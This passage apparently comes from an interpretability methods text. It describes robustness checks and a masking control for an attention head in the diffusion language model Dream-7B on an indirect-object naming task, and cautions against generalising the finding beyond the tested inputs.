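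The most demanding check repeats the ablation and patching under different masks and at different steps. One version adds masks after the answer, as when Dream-7B writes a longer passage. Another puts visible text after the blank, as in "John gave a toy to \_\_\_ and went home". A third masks "to", so the position making the prediction no longer holds a visible word. The researcher should also test the head on partly filled texts saved from Dream-7B's real generation, because hand-made masks may leave out the states that matter.

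As a control, the researcher can mask the giver's name in the second sentence. Nothing then identifies the recipient, so the head should stop favouring "Mary" over "John". Once the sampler fills that blank with "John", the head should favour "Mary" again.

If the effect appears only when a single blank follows a visible "to", the finding carries over only to that kind of input. The researcher could not assume that the head also supplies the indirect object's name whenever Dream-7B generates a sentence about John and Mary.
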